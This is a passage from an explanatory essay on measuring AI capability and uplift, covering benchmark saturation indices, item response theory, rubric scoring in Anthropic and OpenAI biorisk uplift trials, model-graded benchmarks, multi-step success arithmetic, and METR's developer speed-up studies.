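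Their saturation index uses the best score, the fifth-best score and the number of questions, n:

1. Estimate the standard error of each score s as √[s(1 − s) ÷ √n].
2. Square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. This gives the standard error of the gap between the two scores.
3. Divide the gap by its standard error to get R.
4. Calculate the index as e^(−R²), which equals 1 when the scores are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

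An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

The index divides by √n instead of the usual n. Akhtar and colleagues made this change because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and the ordinary formula would make their standard errors tiny. But the change also means the index treats a 500-question test as if it had about 22 questions.

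Suppose the best model scores 82% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 77%. The index is 0.84, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, R would be 1.96, just enough for statistical significance, and the index would be 0.02. So a benchmark can have a high saturation index even when a standard significance test would distinguish its best and fifth-best models.

The overall result depends heavily on this choice. When Akhtar and colleagues used n in place of √n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of the index's five. Using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48.3% in the same band. The ranking of benchmarks was much more stable, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between versions. The study is therefore better evidence of how saturated benchmarks are relative to each other than of how many are saturated.

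The index also doesn't depend on how close the scores are to the ceiling. Five models tied at 20% would get an index of 1, although they might all improve later. Ott and colleagues found many such cases when they grouped 1,079 histories of record scores by shape. Progress levelled off early in 378 of them, while 241 most closely resembled a long standstill followed by a sudden jump.

Some of the factors that Akhtar and colleagues examined have clearer links to saturation than others:

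- **Age:** 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years. This trend was not statistically significant, though age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the analysis combined all the factors.
- **Size:** Larger tests had lower saturation. This is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.
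- **Secrecy:** Private tests were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample included only four private tests, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.
- **Answer format:** Multiple-choice and similar closed formats did no worse than open-ended questions.
- **Authorship:** Tests that experts had curated were less saturated than others of similar age.

### What rescaling cannot recover

The logit scale has no upper limit, but a test still has a maximum score. That score has no finite logit, because its odds are 100 ÷ 0. Near the maximum, a single question can change the logit a great deal. On a 100-question test, going from 50 to 51 correct answers adds 0.04 to the logit, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70.

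Choi ran a simulation to see whether a different scale could do better. The simulation compared a standard scoring model, in which ability has no upper limit, with one in which ability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete mastery of the subject. Choi kept the questions the same and made the simulated test-takers more able, until about a quarter of them answered everything correctly. Choi then checked how well each scale ranked the top 20% by measuring its correlation with their true ability, where a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

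| Share of perfect scores | Correlation, unlimited scale | Correlation, 0-to-1 scale | Distinct ability estimates in the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.545 | 0.537 | 369 and 368 |
| 7.4% | 0.375 | 0.367 | 113 on both |
| 24.7% | 0.276 | 0.281 | 43 on both |

People or AI models that answer every question correctly have identical data, so no formula can rank them. To separate them, an evaluator needs new information, such as results on harder questions or the time each takes to reach a fixed score.

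### Alternatives to a saturated score

Harder questions are the most direct remedy, but they help only if they still measure the same ability. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. A researcher might do the same, but the result then partly measures literature search. Very hard questions are also difficult to write and check, as the errors in FrontierMath show.

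The extra room may not last long, either. When Epoch released the corrected Tier 4 in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 already scored 88%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 98% in September. With 41 private problems, each answer is worth 2.4 points, so Tier 4 can no longer separate models better than GPT-6 Astra. A new test also has its own scale, and comparing its scores with those from the old test requires results from models tested on both.

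Item response theory makes such comparisons easier by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

where θ is ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If a is 1, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, the same step as on the logit scale. Some versions add a minimum probability to allow for guessing.

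Item response theory is most useful when test-takers answer different questions. In another of Choi's simulations, people answered only 12 easy questions, and the task was to estimate how they would do on the full set of 25. The typical error was 0.10 with item response theory and 0.24 with the plain share of correct answers. But when very able people answered the full set, the plain share had a smaller error (0.054 compared with 0.094), because item response theory pulled their estimates towards the average of the earlier, less able group.

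The formula assumes that a single ability explains success on every question. This is doubtful for AI models, which can be strong at mathematics and weak at using a web browser. The scale's zero point and unit are also conventions, often based on the average and spread of whoever took the test. When Choi kept the same 200 people and the same questions but recalibrated the scale with stronger test-takers alongside them, the 200 people's estimates shifted by 71% of the scale's spread. Analysts can prevent such shifts by fixing some questions or test-takers as reference points.

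The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a single capability score for each model, so newer benchmarks can extend the scale after older ones saturate. It depends on enough models having been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, and on one number being a fair summary of what a model can do. If faulty questions lower a benchmark's real ceiling to 84% but the analysis assumes that scores can reach 100%, models stuck near 84% will look less capable than they are.

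Davidson and colleagues proposed a different unit in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement, such as the benefit of giving a model tools, as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score by the same amount. If a tool raises a model's score from 60% to 70%, and similar models needed four times as much training compute to score 70% as to score 60%, the compute-equivalent gain is 4.

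This unit can describe a small gain near the ceiling as the large improvement it may be, but it also magnifies measurement errors there. Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds 1 to the logit. A one-point error in the score would then change the compute estimate as follows:

| Score | Score with a one-point error | Apparent change in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 1.1 times |
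| 95% | 96% | 1.7 times |
| 98% | 99% | 5 times |

The conversion relies on a known and stable relationship between compute and scores. Evaluators have to estimate this relationship from models that may also differ in their data and training methods, and they often have to extrapolate beyond the largest model they have tested. A perfect score has no compute equivalent.

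## From a score gain to a change in risk

Safety teams want to know how much AI raises the chance that someone causes harm. They can't test that directly, so they often have people write plans and have experts score them. A plan that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to work.

Suppose two people write plans for a footbridge and engineers mark the plans against a 100-point rubric. One plan scores 30 and the other 60, but neither gets the load calculation right, so the chance of a working bridge is zero for both. Conversely, if a plan scores 95 because of one fatal mistake, fixing that mistake adds only 5 points but makes a working bridge possible.

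Whoever writes the rubric chooses the weights, which affect the ratio. In the table, AI users describe the site and materials much better but do no better on the calculations.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of description points earned | 40% | 90% | 2.3 |
| Share of calculation points earned | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Total if description carries 80% of the weight | 36% | 76% | 2.1 |
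| Total if calculation carries 80% of the weight | 24% | 34% | 1.4 |

Easy criteria have a similar effect. If the engineers add 20 points that every plan earns, scores of 30 and 60 become 50 and 80, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.6 even though the plans are the same.

### Anthropic's 2025 planning trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical bioweapons attacker. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

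| Group | Mean score | Difference from control | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53 |

Every plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. The 2.53 figure is therefore a ratio of scores, and the trial provides no ratio of success rates.

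Anthropic had set two thresholds. An uplift of at least 5 times, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk, and an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. With a control score of 25%, these thresholds required the following scores:

| Threshold | Score needed with AI |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 125% |
| Raw uplift of 0.8, read as a difference | 105% |
| 2.8 times | 70% |

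If the rubric stopped at 100%, no model could have reached the high-risk level on either criterion, because a perfect score would have been 4 times the control group's score. Both criteria become reachable when the control group scores 20% or less, so Anthropic may have expected a weaker control group. The system card does not define "raw uplift", which could also mean the assisted score itself. In that case, a score of 80% would have been enough.

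The 2.8 threshold was reachable, and Opus 4 came close to it, but the trial was too small to show whether the model's true ratio was above or below the threshold. Anthropic doesn't say next to the scores whether "± 13%" is a standard deviation, a standard error or half of a 95% interval. With nine people per group, these readings give rough 95% intervals for the ratio of 1.8 to 3.6, 0.8 to 7.6 and 1.4 to 4.4 respectively, all of which include 2.8. The control group's mean was also sensitive to individual scores. If one of the nine control participants had scored 70% instead of 25%, the mean would have risen to 30% and the ratio would have dropped to 2.1.

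### Criticism and Anthropic's reasoning

Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out the problem with the 5-times threshold soon after the release, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They asked whether it implied a score of 125%, which would make sense only if scores could exceed 100%. The system card doesn't specify whether they can. Ho and Berg accepted that publishing the rubric might help an attacker. But the range of possible scores is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, and without it outsiders can do little except trust the company.

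Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards. They believed the evaluations gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but that the danger was still plausible.

Anthropic reasoned similarly about Opus 4. The model's result of 2.53 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stronger protections, so it released the model with them as a precaution. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks, which also depend on hands-on knowledge, materials and persistence, but said it had kept a similar threshold to be conservative.

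Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that such trials show AI could plausibly help a non-expert attacker more than the internet does. It also reports a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift. All the participants, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on the fairly basic tasks. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on knowledge may be less of a barrier than many believe, but the sample was too small to confirm or rule that out.

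The unreachable threshold did no obvious harm in 2025, because Anthropic did not wait for a model to cross it. A company that did wait could have reported an uplift below the high-risk level even when a model produced perfect scores.

### Points and fatal errors in the later trials

Anthropic's later trials set thresholds for critical failures as well as scores. In the Claude Opus 4.5 trial, PhD-level biologists wrote a laboratory protocol, which was assessed for 18 possible critical failures using Deloitte's rubric. Anthropic had registered in advance that a mean score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal of increasing capability.

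| Model used | Mean score | Mean critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 5.8 |

Between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5, the mean score rose by 66% and critical failures fell by 39%. Neither number measures the change in the share of protocols that would work. Anthropic notes that a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unusable, and protocols produced with the best model still averaged nearly six critical failures.

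The 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview gave participants 16 hours and used a 96-point rubric, again with 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic reports the group sizes and most of the failure counts in its text but shows the mean scores in a chart. The two scores in the table come from *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of that part of the system card, and the control group's 11.6 failures come from *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial wiki page. The wiki's figure for Opus 4.6 is 0.1 lower than Anthropic's, so its control figure is best treated as approximate.

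| Group | Size | Mean score | Mean critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | 0.27 | About 11.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | Shown only in a chart | 6.6 |
| With Mythos Preview | 12 people | Shown only in a chart | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 0.68 | 4.0 |

*Section 2* reports lowest and highest mean scores of 0.27 and 0.68, so people with Mythos Preview scored at most 2.5 times as high as the control group. No participant wrote a complete protocol, and the number of working protocols was 0 of 12 with Mythos Preview and 0 of 6 with the internet alone. Because only 12 people used Mythos Preview, their result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same number as the best one written with Opus 4.6.

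Anthropic had tightened its threshold since the Opus 4.5 trial. It now called a result notable if the assisted group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the total, because the task concerned a known, published procedure. The group using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which missed this threshold but would have met the earlier one of 4.5. The two trials are not strictly comparable, since participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and three in the later one. But a reader who checks only whether each model met its threshold would see two misses and might conclude that little had changed.

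The stricter benchmark has good arguments behind it, since an average of four critical failures is far from success if one is enough to ruin a protocol. But the looser benchmark would have given an earlier warning. Anthropic did not treat the missed benchmark as proof of safety. It judged its threshold for help with known weapons to be "likely crossed" and applied safeguards (*Section 2*). It also warned that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap between writing the procedure down and carrying it out.

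### OpenAI's 2024 study and the meaning of "not significant"

An earlier trial led to a dispute about statistics rather than thresholds. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped people with written biology tasks. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and OpenAI gave a randomly chosen half of each group GPT-4 as well. Graders scored the answers out of 10.

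| Mean gain with GPT-4, out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

All four gains favoured GPT-4, but OpenAI reported that they were not statistically significant and described the result as at most a mild uplift.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, objected to this reading shortly afterwards. OpenAI had corrected for testing many outcomes at once, which makes it harder for any one result to count as statistically significant. Marcus argued that the correction was too strict for a safety study, and that the consistent gains were a reason to worry.

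Correcting for multiple comparisons is normal when the main concern is a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of outcomes, but this makes the study miss more real effects. Marcus is right that this trade-off looks different when the effect is help with a weapon, and "not significant" does not mean that GPT-4 made no difference. However, OpenAI was also right not to present the largest of several gains as established.

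Neither side could say how much a 0.88-point gain would change an attacker's chance of success. A statistically significant result would have shown that GPT-4 improved the graded answers. That improvement could have left the danger unchanged if the extra points came from minor details, or raised it considerably if they came from correcting errors that would have made an attack fail.

### When the grader is a model

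Many AI benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured how small a gain such benchmarks can detect. Nine judge models scored the answers of 42 AI systems from 0 to 5, three times each, as part of a dataset of 350,000 judgments. Anand separated the real differences between systems from several kinds of noise.

The variance of the error in a system's score is roughly

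A ÷ questions + B ÷ judges + terms that shrink with both

where A reflects systems doing relatively better on some questions than on others, and B reflects judges disagreeing about which systems are better. More questions reduce A's contribution but do nothing about B. On items from the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, going from 30 questions to 805 lowered the smallest detectable difference only from 0.58 points to 0.41, because the study was still counting on a single judge.

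Anand compared these limits with gains that published papers had claimed:

| Type of claim | Claims | Median gain | Smallest detectable difference | Claims below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on MT-Bench, converted to 0–5 | 17 | 0.17 points | 0.54 points | All 17 |
| Win rates against another system | 53 | 7.0 percentage points | About 10 percentage points | 37 (70%) |

The win-rate row assumes one judge, but 27 of the 53 claims still fell below the limit with two judges. In these comparisons, the judge picks the better of two answers, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A paper that always listed its own system first could therefore get more than the median claimed gain from the order alone.

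A gain below the limit can still be real. If the reported gain is 0.28 points and the limit is 0.54, the 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to +0.82, so the data are consistent with a modest loss as well as a large gain.

The result comes from a single-author preprint, and the panel of judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, which adds disagreement among the judges. Anand also scored the MT-Bench answers with a generic rubric. The benchmark's own scoring instructions are more precise, but at 30 questions they lowered the detectable difference only from 0.61 to 0.56, still more than three times the median MT-Bench claim. The comparison with MT-Bench is the strongest part because Anand measured the limit on that benchmark. The share of claims below the limit is much less certain for benchmarks Anand didn't measure.

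Human grading can be unreliable too. In a matched comparison, Anand found that model judges were more self-consistent than human experts. Anthropic also reported low scoring reliability on one of its expert-graded knowledge tests, after Opus 4 outscored experts on 17 of 33 questions and the older Sonnet 3.7 on 18.

### Chains of steps

Real tasks often consist of many steps that must all succeed. If a task has ten independent steps and a person succeeds at each one 80% of the time, the chance of finishing is 0.8^10, or about 11%. At 90% per step, it is about 35%.

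| Success at each step | Success at all ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

With one point awarded per step, the average score would rise from 80% to 90%, a ratio of about 1.1, while the number of people who finish would more than triple. So a rubric can understate a change in risk as well as overstate it.

A protocol in Anthropic's trials can have up to 18 critical failures. If each failure is equally likely and independent of the others, an average of 6.6 failures would mean that 0.03% of protocols have none, and an average of 4.3 would mean that 0.7% have none. The average falls by about a third, while flawless protocols become 27 times as common but remain very rare. On the same assumptions, 0.6% of protocols would be flawless at the earlier benchmark of 4.5 failures, and 15% at the later benchmark of 1.8.

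The same arithmetic is behind a well-known argument about AI progress. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in smaller language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model must get every digit of a long sum right, its score stays near zero and then climbs quickly, even though its accuracy on each digit improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit to the same models' answers, the progress looked smooth.

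This is a good argument for tracking partial credit when forecasting, because partial credit shows improvement before anyone finishes the task. But the jump in completed tasks is still real. Nine correct digits out of ten are useless to someone who needs the whole sum to be right, and a risk assessment usually concerns the whole task.

One step that AI doesn't improve can limit the benefit of improving all the others. Suppose AI raises the success rate on nine steps from 80% to 95%, but the tenth stays at 1%. End-to-end success rises from 0.13% to 0.63%, and it could not exceed 1% even if AI made the nine steps perfect. If the tenth step is impossible, the uplift in completed tasks is zero, however well people do on the others. The Active Site trial found a milder version of this pattern. AI users were ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps but did not complete the full sequence more often.

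The examples assume that the steps are independent, but in real tasks they often aren't. People who are good at one step tend to be good at the next. If half the participants succeed at each step 95% of the time and the other half 65%, the average is still 80% per step, but 31% of all participants finish instead of 11%.

Retries matter even more. Suppose people notice each failure and can try every step up to three times. At 80% per try, they finish all ten steps 92% of the time, and at 90% per try, 99%. The same improvement from AI now adds only 7 percentage points, compared with 24 without retries. A short trial may therefore exaggerate the benefit to a patient attacker who could eventually succeed without AI. It may also miss a benefit that takes months to appear.

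### What a risk estimate needs

If AI does not change how many people try something, then

extra successes = attempts × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI)

The formula uses the difference in real-world success rates. A ratio gives this difference only if the real-world baseline is also known, because the difference equals baseline × (ratio − 1). The table applies a ratio of 3.4 to 1,000 attempts.

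| Real-world success without AI | Success with AI | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 120 |
| 0.5% | 1.7% | 12 |
| 0.005% | 0.017% | 0.12 |

AI makes success 3.4 times as likely in every row, but the number of extra successes varies by a factor of 1,000. Even when the baseline is very low, the extra successes can still matter if each would be catastrophic, so the estimate also has to include the harm from each one.

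AI may encourage more people to try, which a trial with a fixed number of participants can't detect. In the second row, suppose attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Successes then go from 5 to 25.5, an increase of 20.5. The higher success rate on the original 1,000 attempts accounts for 12 of these, and the 500 new attempts account for the other 8.5.

A rubric score can't go into the formula until someone estimates how often plans with that score would succeed. Anthropic says it is not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into the real world and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. The accuracy of such a model depends on its assumptions about the baseline and the steps the trial left out, so the model is more useful when the company publishes those assumptions.

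### Carrying an uplift figure to another population

Trial participants are rarely the people whose behaviour matters. Even if a trial measures success rates well, applying its result to a population with a different baseline requires an assumption about what stays the same. The table shows predicted success rates with AI in two other populations, based on a trial result of 5% without AI and 17% with it.

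| Measure assumed to stay the same | Prediction at a 0.5% baseline | Prediction at a 20% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Difference (12 points) | 12.5% | 32.0% |
| Risk ratio (3.4) | 1.7% | 68.0% |
| Odds ratio (3.9) | 1.9% | 49.3% |
| Share of the gap closed (12.6%) | 13.1% | 30.1% |

At the low baseline, which is probably closer to a would-be attacker's situation, the two ratios give nearly the same prediction. The difference predicts 120 extra successes per 1,000 attempts, ten times the risk ratio's 12.

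Medical statisticians have argued for decades about whether to express a treatment's effect as a ratio or a difference, because doctors must apply trial results to patients who are healthier or sicker than the participants. Some favour ratios. Deeks, in *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic for meta-analysis of clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2002), compared results across hundreds of medical reviews and found that ratios generally varied less between trials than differences did.

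Supporters of ratios disagree about which one to use. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues, in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research* (2022), preferred the odds ratio because the possible values of a risk ratio depend on the baseline. Xiao, Chu and colleagues replied in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2022) that odds ratios also change with the baseline in real data, even though they can take any value at every baseline.

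Differences are useful partly because decision-makers need to count extra successes. They also average properly across groups, so if a trial reports them separately for trained and untrained people, an analyst can reweight them to match another population. Suppose AI adds 20 points for trained people and 5 for untrained people. A trial with equal numbers of each would show a gain of 12.5 points, but a population that is 90% untrained would gain 6.5. Reweighting works only for kinds of people the trial included, and only if AI helps each group as much outside the trial as in it.

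A more promising approach is to ask how the AI helps. Suppose it raises the success rate on one required step from 25% to 85% and changes nothing else. People who complete the other steps 20% of the time then go from 5% to 17% overall, and people who complete them 2% of the time go from 0.5% to 1.7%. Both rates rise by a factor of 3.4, so the risk ratio carries over between groups. But if the AI offers a separate way to succeed, which works for 12.6% of the people who would otherwise fail, then the share of the gap to 100% that it closes carries over instead.

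For a long physical task, the first description seems more realistic, because advice from a chatbot rarely replaces every other requirement. That favours the risk ratio as a starting point, provided the new population is similar to the volunteers in the step that AI improves, but attackers may differ there. Ho and Berg note that even laboratory trials could overestimate uplift by supplying equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get, or underestimate it because participants have less time and motivation. An estimate for real attackers should therefore show predictions under more than one measure, with the assumed baseline beside each.

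## Uplift measured in time and speed

When two groups both succeed at nearly every task, the time they take can still differ. Suppose people finish 98% of routine tasks with either of two assistants, but take an average of 60 minutes with the old one and 20 with the new one. The new assistant gives a speed-up of 60 ÷ 20 = 3. A speed-up has no upper limit, because the time can always fall closer to zero.

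If a task takes T₀ hours without the assistance and T₁ hours with it, then:

- speed-up = T₀ ÷ T₁
- share of time saved = 1 − (1 ÷ speed-up)
- increase in output per hour = speed-up − 1

| Change in time per task | Speed-up | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 19% more | 0.84 | −16% |
| 20% less | 1.25 | +25% |
| 33% less | 1.5 | +50% |
| 50% less | 2 | +100% |
| 90% less | 10 | +900% |
| 95% less | 20 | +1,900% |

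The share of time saved is bounded at 100%, so going from "90% less time" to "95% less time" looks like a small step, but it doubles the output per hour. Speed-ups can make a small saving look large. On a one-hour task, going from a 10x to a 20x speed-up saves only three more minutes, while going from 1x to 2x saves 30.

"50% faster" means a speed-up of 1.5, which saves a third of the time. The phrase is also easy to misread as taking half the time, which would be 100% faster.

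Failed attempts complicate all of these measures. Suppose ten people attempt a task without AI. Five finish in four hours each, and the other five give up after eight. With AI, nine finish in four hours each and one gives up after eight. Among those who finish, the speed-up is 1, as if AI made no difference. Dividing all the hours worked by the number of finished tasks gives 12 hours without AI and 4.9 with it, a ratio of 2.5.

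### METR's developer trials

In METR's first trial of how AI affects working time, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects between February and June 2025, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers had believed that AI made them faster.

The tools in that trial are long out of date, but the gap between what people believed and what was measured still matters because many uplift figures come from surveys. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of the company's staff gave little evidence about the overall risk from automated research. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

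METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The speed-ups in the table are converted from METR's figures.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
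| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

METR describes the later results as a "speedup of −18%" and "−4%". The minus sign refers to the time taken, so these are improvements, but a reader could mistake a negative speedup for a slowdown. METR's phrase "20% slowdown" for the first trial is also ambiguous, since it could mean 20% more time or a 20% fall in speed, which would mean 25% more time.

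Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect. More basically, METR distrusted the estimates because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed were holding back certain tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

A trial can miss a large effect if developers withhold even a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has six tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. On all eight, AI cuts the total from 70 hours to 34, a speed-up of about 2.1 times. If the developer withholds the last two, the trial finds no speed-up.

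The trial had other problems, which METR considered less severe:

- Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it was.
- Some said that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, so the times did not describe equal results.
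- Some worked on something else while an agent ran. If a developer instructs an agent for one hour and it runs for another three, the developer could record one hour or four. For a task that takes four hours by hand, the speed-up would be 4 or 1.

METR cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to work without AI. METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds and that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but it calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

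People may also get worse at working without AI, which would raise the estimated speed-up. *Cyborg evals* argues that software engineers now depend so heavily on language models that they would be much slower without them than engineers used to be. In the essay's example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 now takes 20 without AI. If the same task takes four hours with AI, the speed-up is 2 against the old baseline and 5 against the new one. The larger figure is right for an employer whose staff are about to lose access to AI, but it exaggerates how much more productive engineers have become since 2024.

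In February 2026, METR said it was changing its study design and listed several options. Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop people from picking tasks to suit the condition, but refusals to take part would become a bigger problem, and the study would need more participants to detect the same effect. Shorter, better-paid experiments might keep more people in the study. Another option was to give everyone the same task.

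### The fixed-task pilot

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, describes a pilot of that last option. Every participant had the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time.

Participants using Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to match the result that participants using Opus 4.6 reached in 8 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4).

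This design solves two of the earlier problems, since participants can't hold back tasks and nobody has to work without AI. However, the baseline is now an older AI, so the 1.8 is the gain from switching models. Speed-ups multiply, so if Opus 4.6 made this work 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, Fable 5 would make it 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down as much as the tools in METR's first trial did, Fable 5 would make the work only 1.5 times as fast. The pilot had no group working without AI, so its results are consistent with either case.

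The 1.8 compares how long the two groups took to reach one particular result, so it doesn't mean that the Fable 5 group's script ran 1.8 times as fast as the other group's. A different result could give a different speed-up. Suppose people with the old model cut the script's running time by 30% after 4 hours and 40% after 8, while people with the new model reach the same levels after 3 and 4.4 hours. The speed-up is 1.3 at the 30% level and 1.8 at the 40% level. Optimisation often slows down once the easy improvements are gone, so a harder target may give a larger speed-up.

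The eight hours were active human work. If Fable 5 spent longer than Opus 4.6 running on its own between instructions, people would have saved less calendar time than the speed-up implies.

A script's running time is easy to measure, and participants can tell quickly whether a change has helped. Much research has no such measure, so the same models might speed it up less. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main reports.

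### From one task to a whole project

A speed-up on one task usually overstates the gain on the project it belongs to. If a share s of the original time becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ k]

Suppose a project takes ten hours, half of it coding and half testing and discussion. AI doubles the speed of the coding, which then takes 2.5 hours instead of five. The whole project now takes 7.5 hours, so the overall speed-up is 10 ÷ 7.5 = 1.33. Even if the coding took no time, the overall speed-up would be only 2.

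Company announcements often report a speedup for part of a process. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it said that its protein design experts had used Mythos 5 to accelerate "aspects of the drug design process by around 10 times". The speedup for the whole process depends on how much of the total time those aspects originally took.

| Share of the original time that becomes 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up | Limit if that share took no time |
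|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

Averaging speed-ups across tasks causes a similar error. If one ten-hour task now takes one hour and another still takes ten, the speed-ups are 10 and 1, which average 5.5. But the total time falls only from 20 hours to 11, a speed-up of 1.8.

The formula holds only if the rest of the work stays the same, but faster coding can add to that work. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. If checking and repairing the AI's code adds an hour to the ten-hour project above, the overall speed-up falls from 1.33 to 1.18.

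People may also write more code when coding takes less time, which the formula doesn't account for. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and doesn't claim that engineers were finishing eight times as many projects, which would follow if every project still needed the same amount of code.

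Even if eight times as much code overstates the productivity gain, the gain could still be large. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than double individual researchers' productivity.

In a common textbook model, if people keep spending a share s of their time on coding, producing eight times as much code multiplies their total output by 8^s. Output doubles if coding takes a third of their time and grows by a factor of 2.8 if it takes half. But this assumes that each new line is as useful as the old ones. If eight times the lines were worth only four times the code, these factors would fall to 1.6 and 2. The estimate therefore depends on the quality of the extra code, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

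Someone who uses AI to build ten minor tools that nobody needed before may report an enormous speed-up on each, with little added value. For this reason, METR's surveys cover speed (how long tasks take) separately from value (what a person's team or managers would find useful).

OpenAI tried to estimate the value of coding agents by asking its researchers what they would give up to keep theirs for three months. The median answer to one version of the question was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, the agents would have to multiply the remaining team's output by about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.6) to make up for the loss. If output grows only with the square root of headcount, a factor of about 1.3 would be enough. The researchers were answering a hypothetical question, so neither number is a measured gain.

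### What "twice as fast" means at Anthropic

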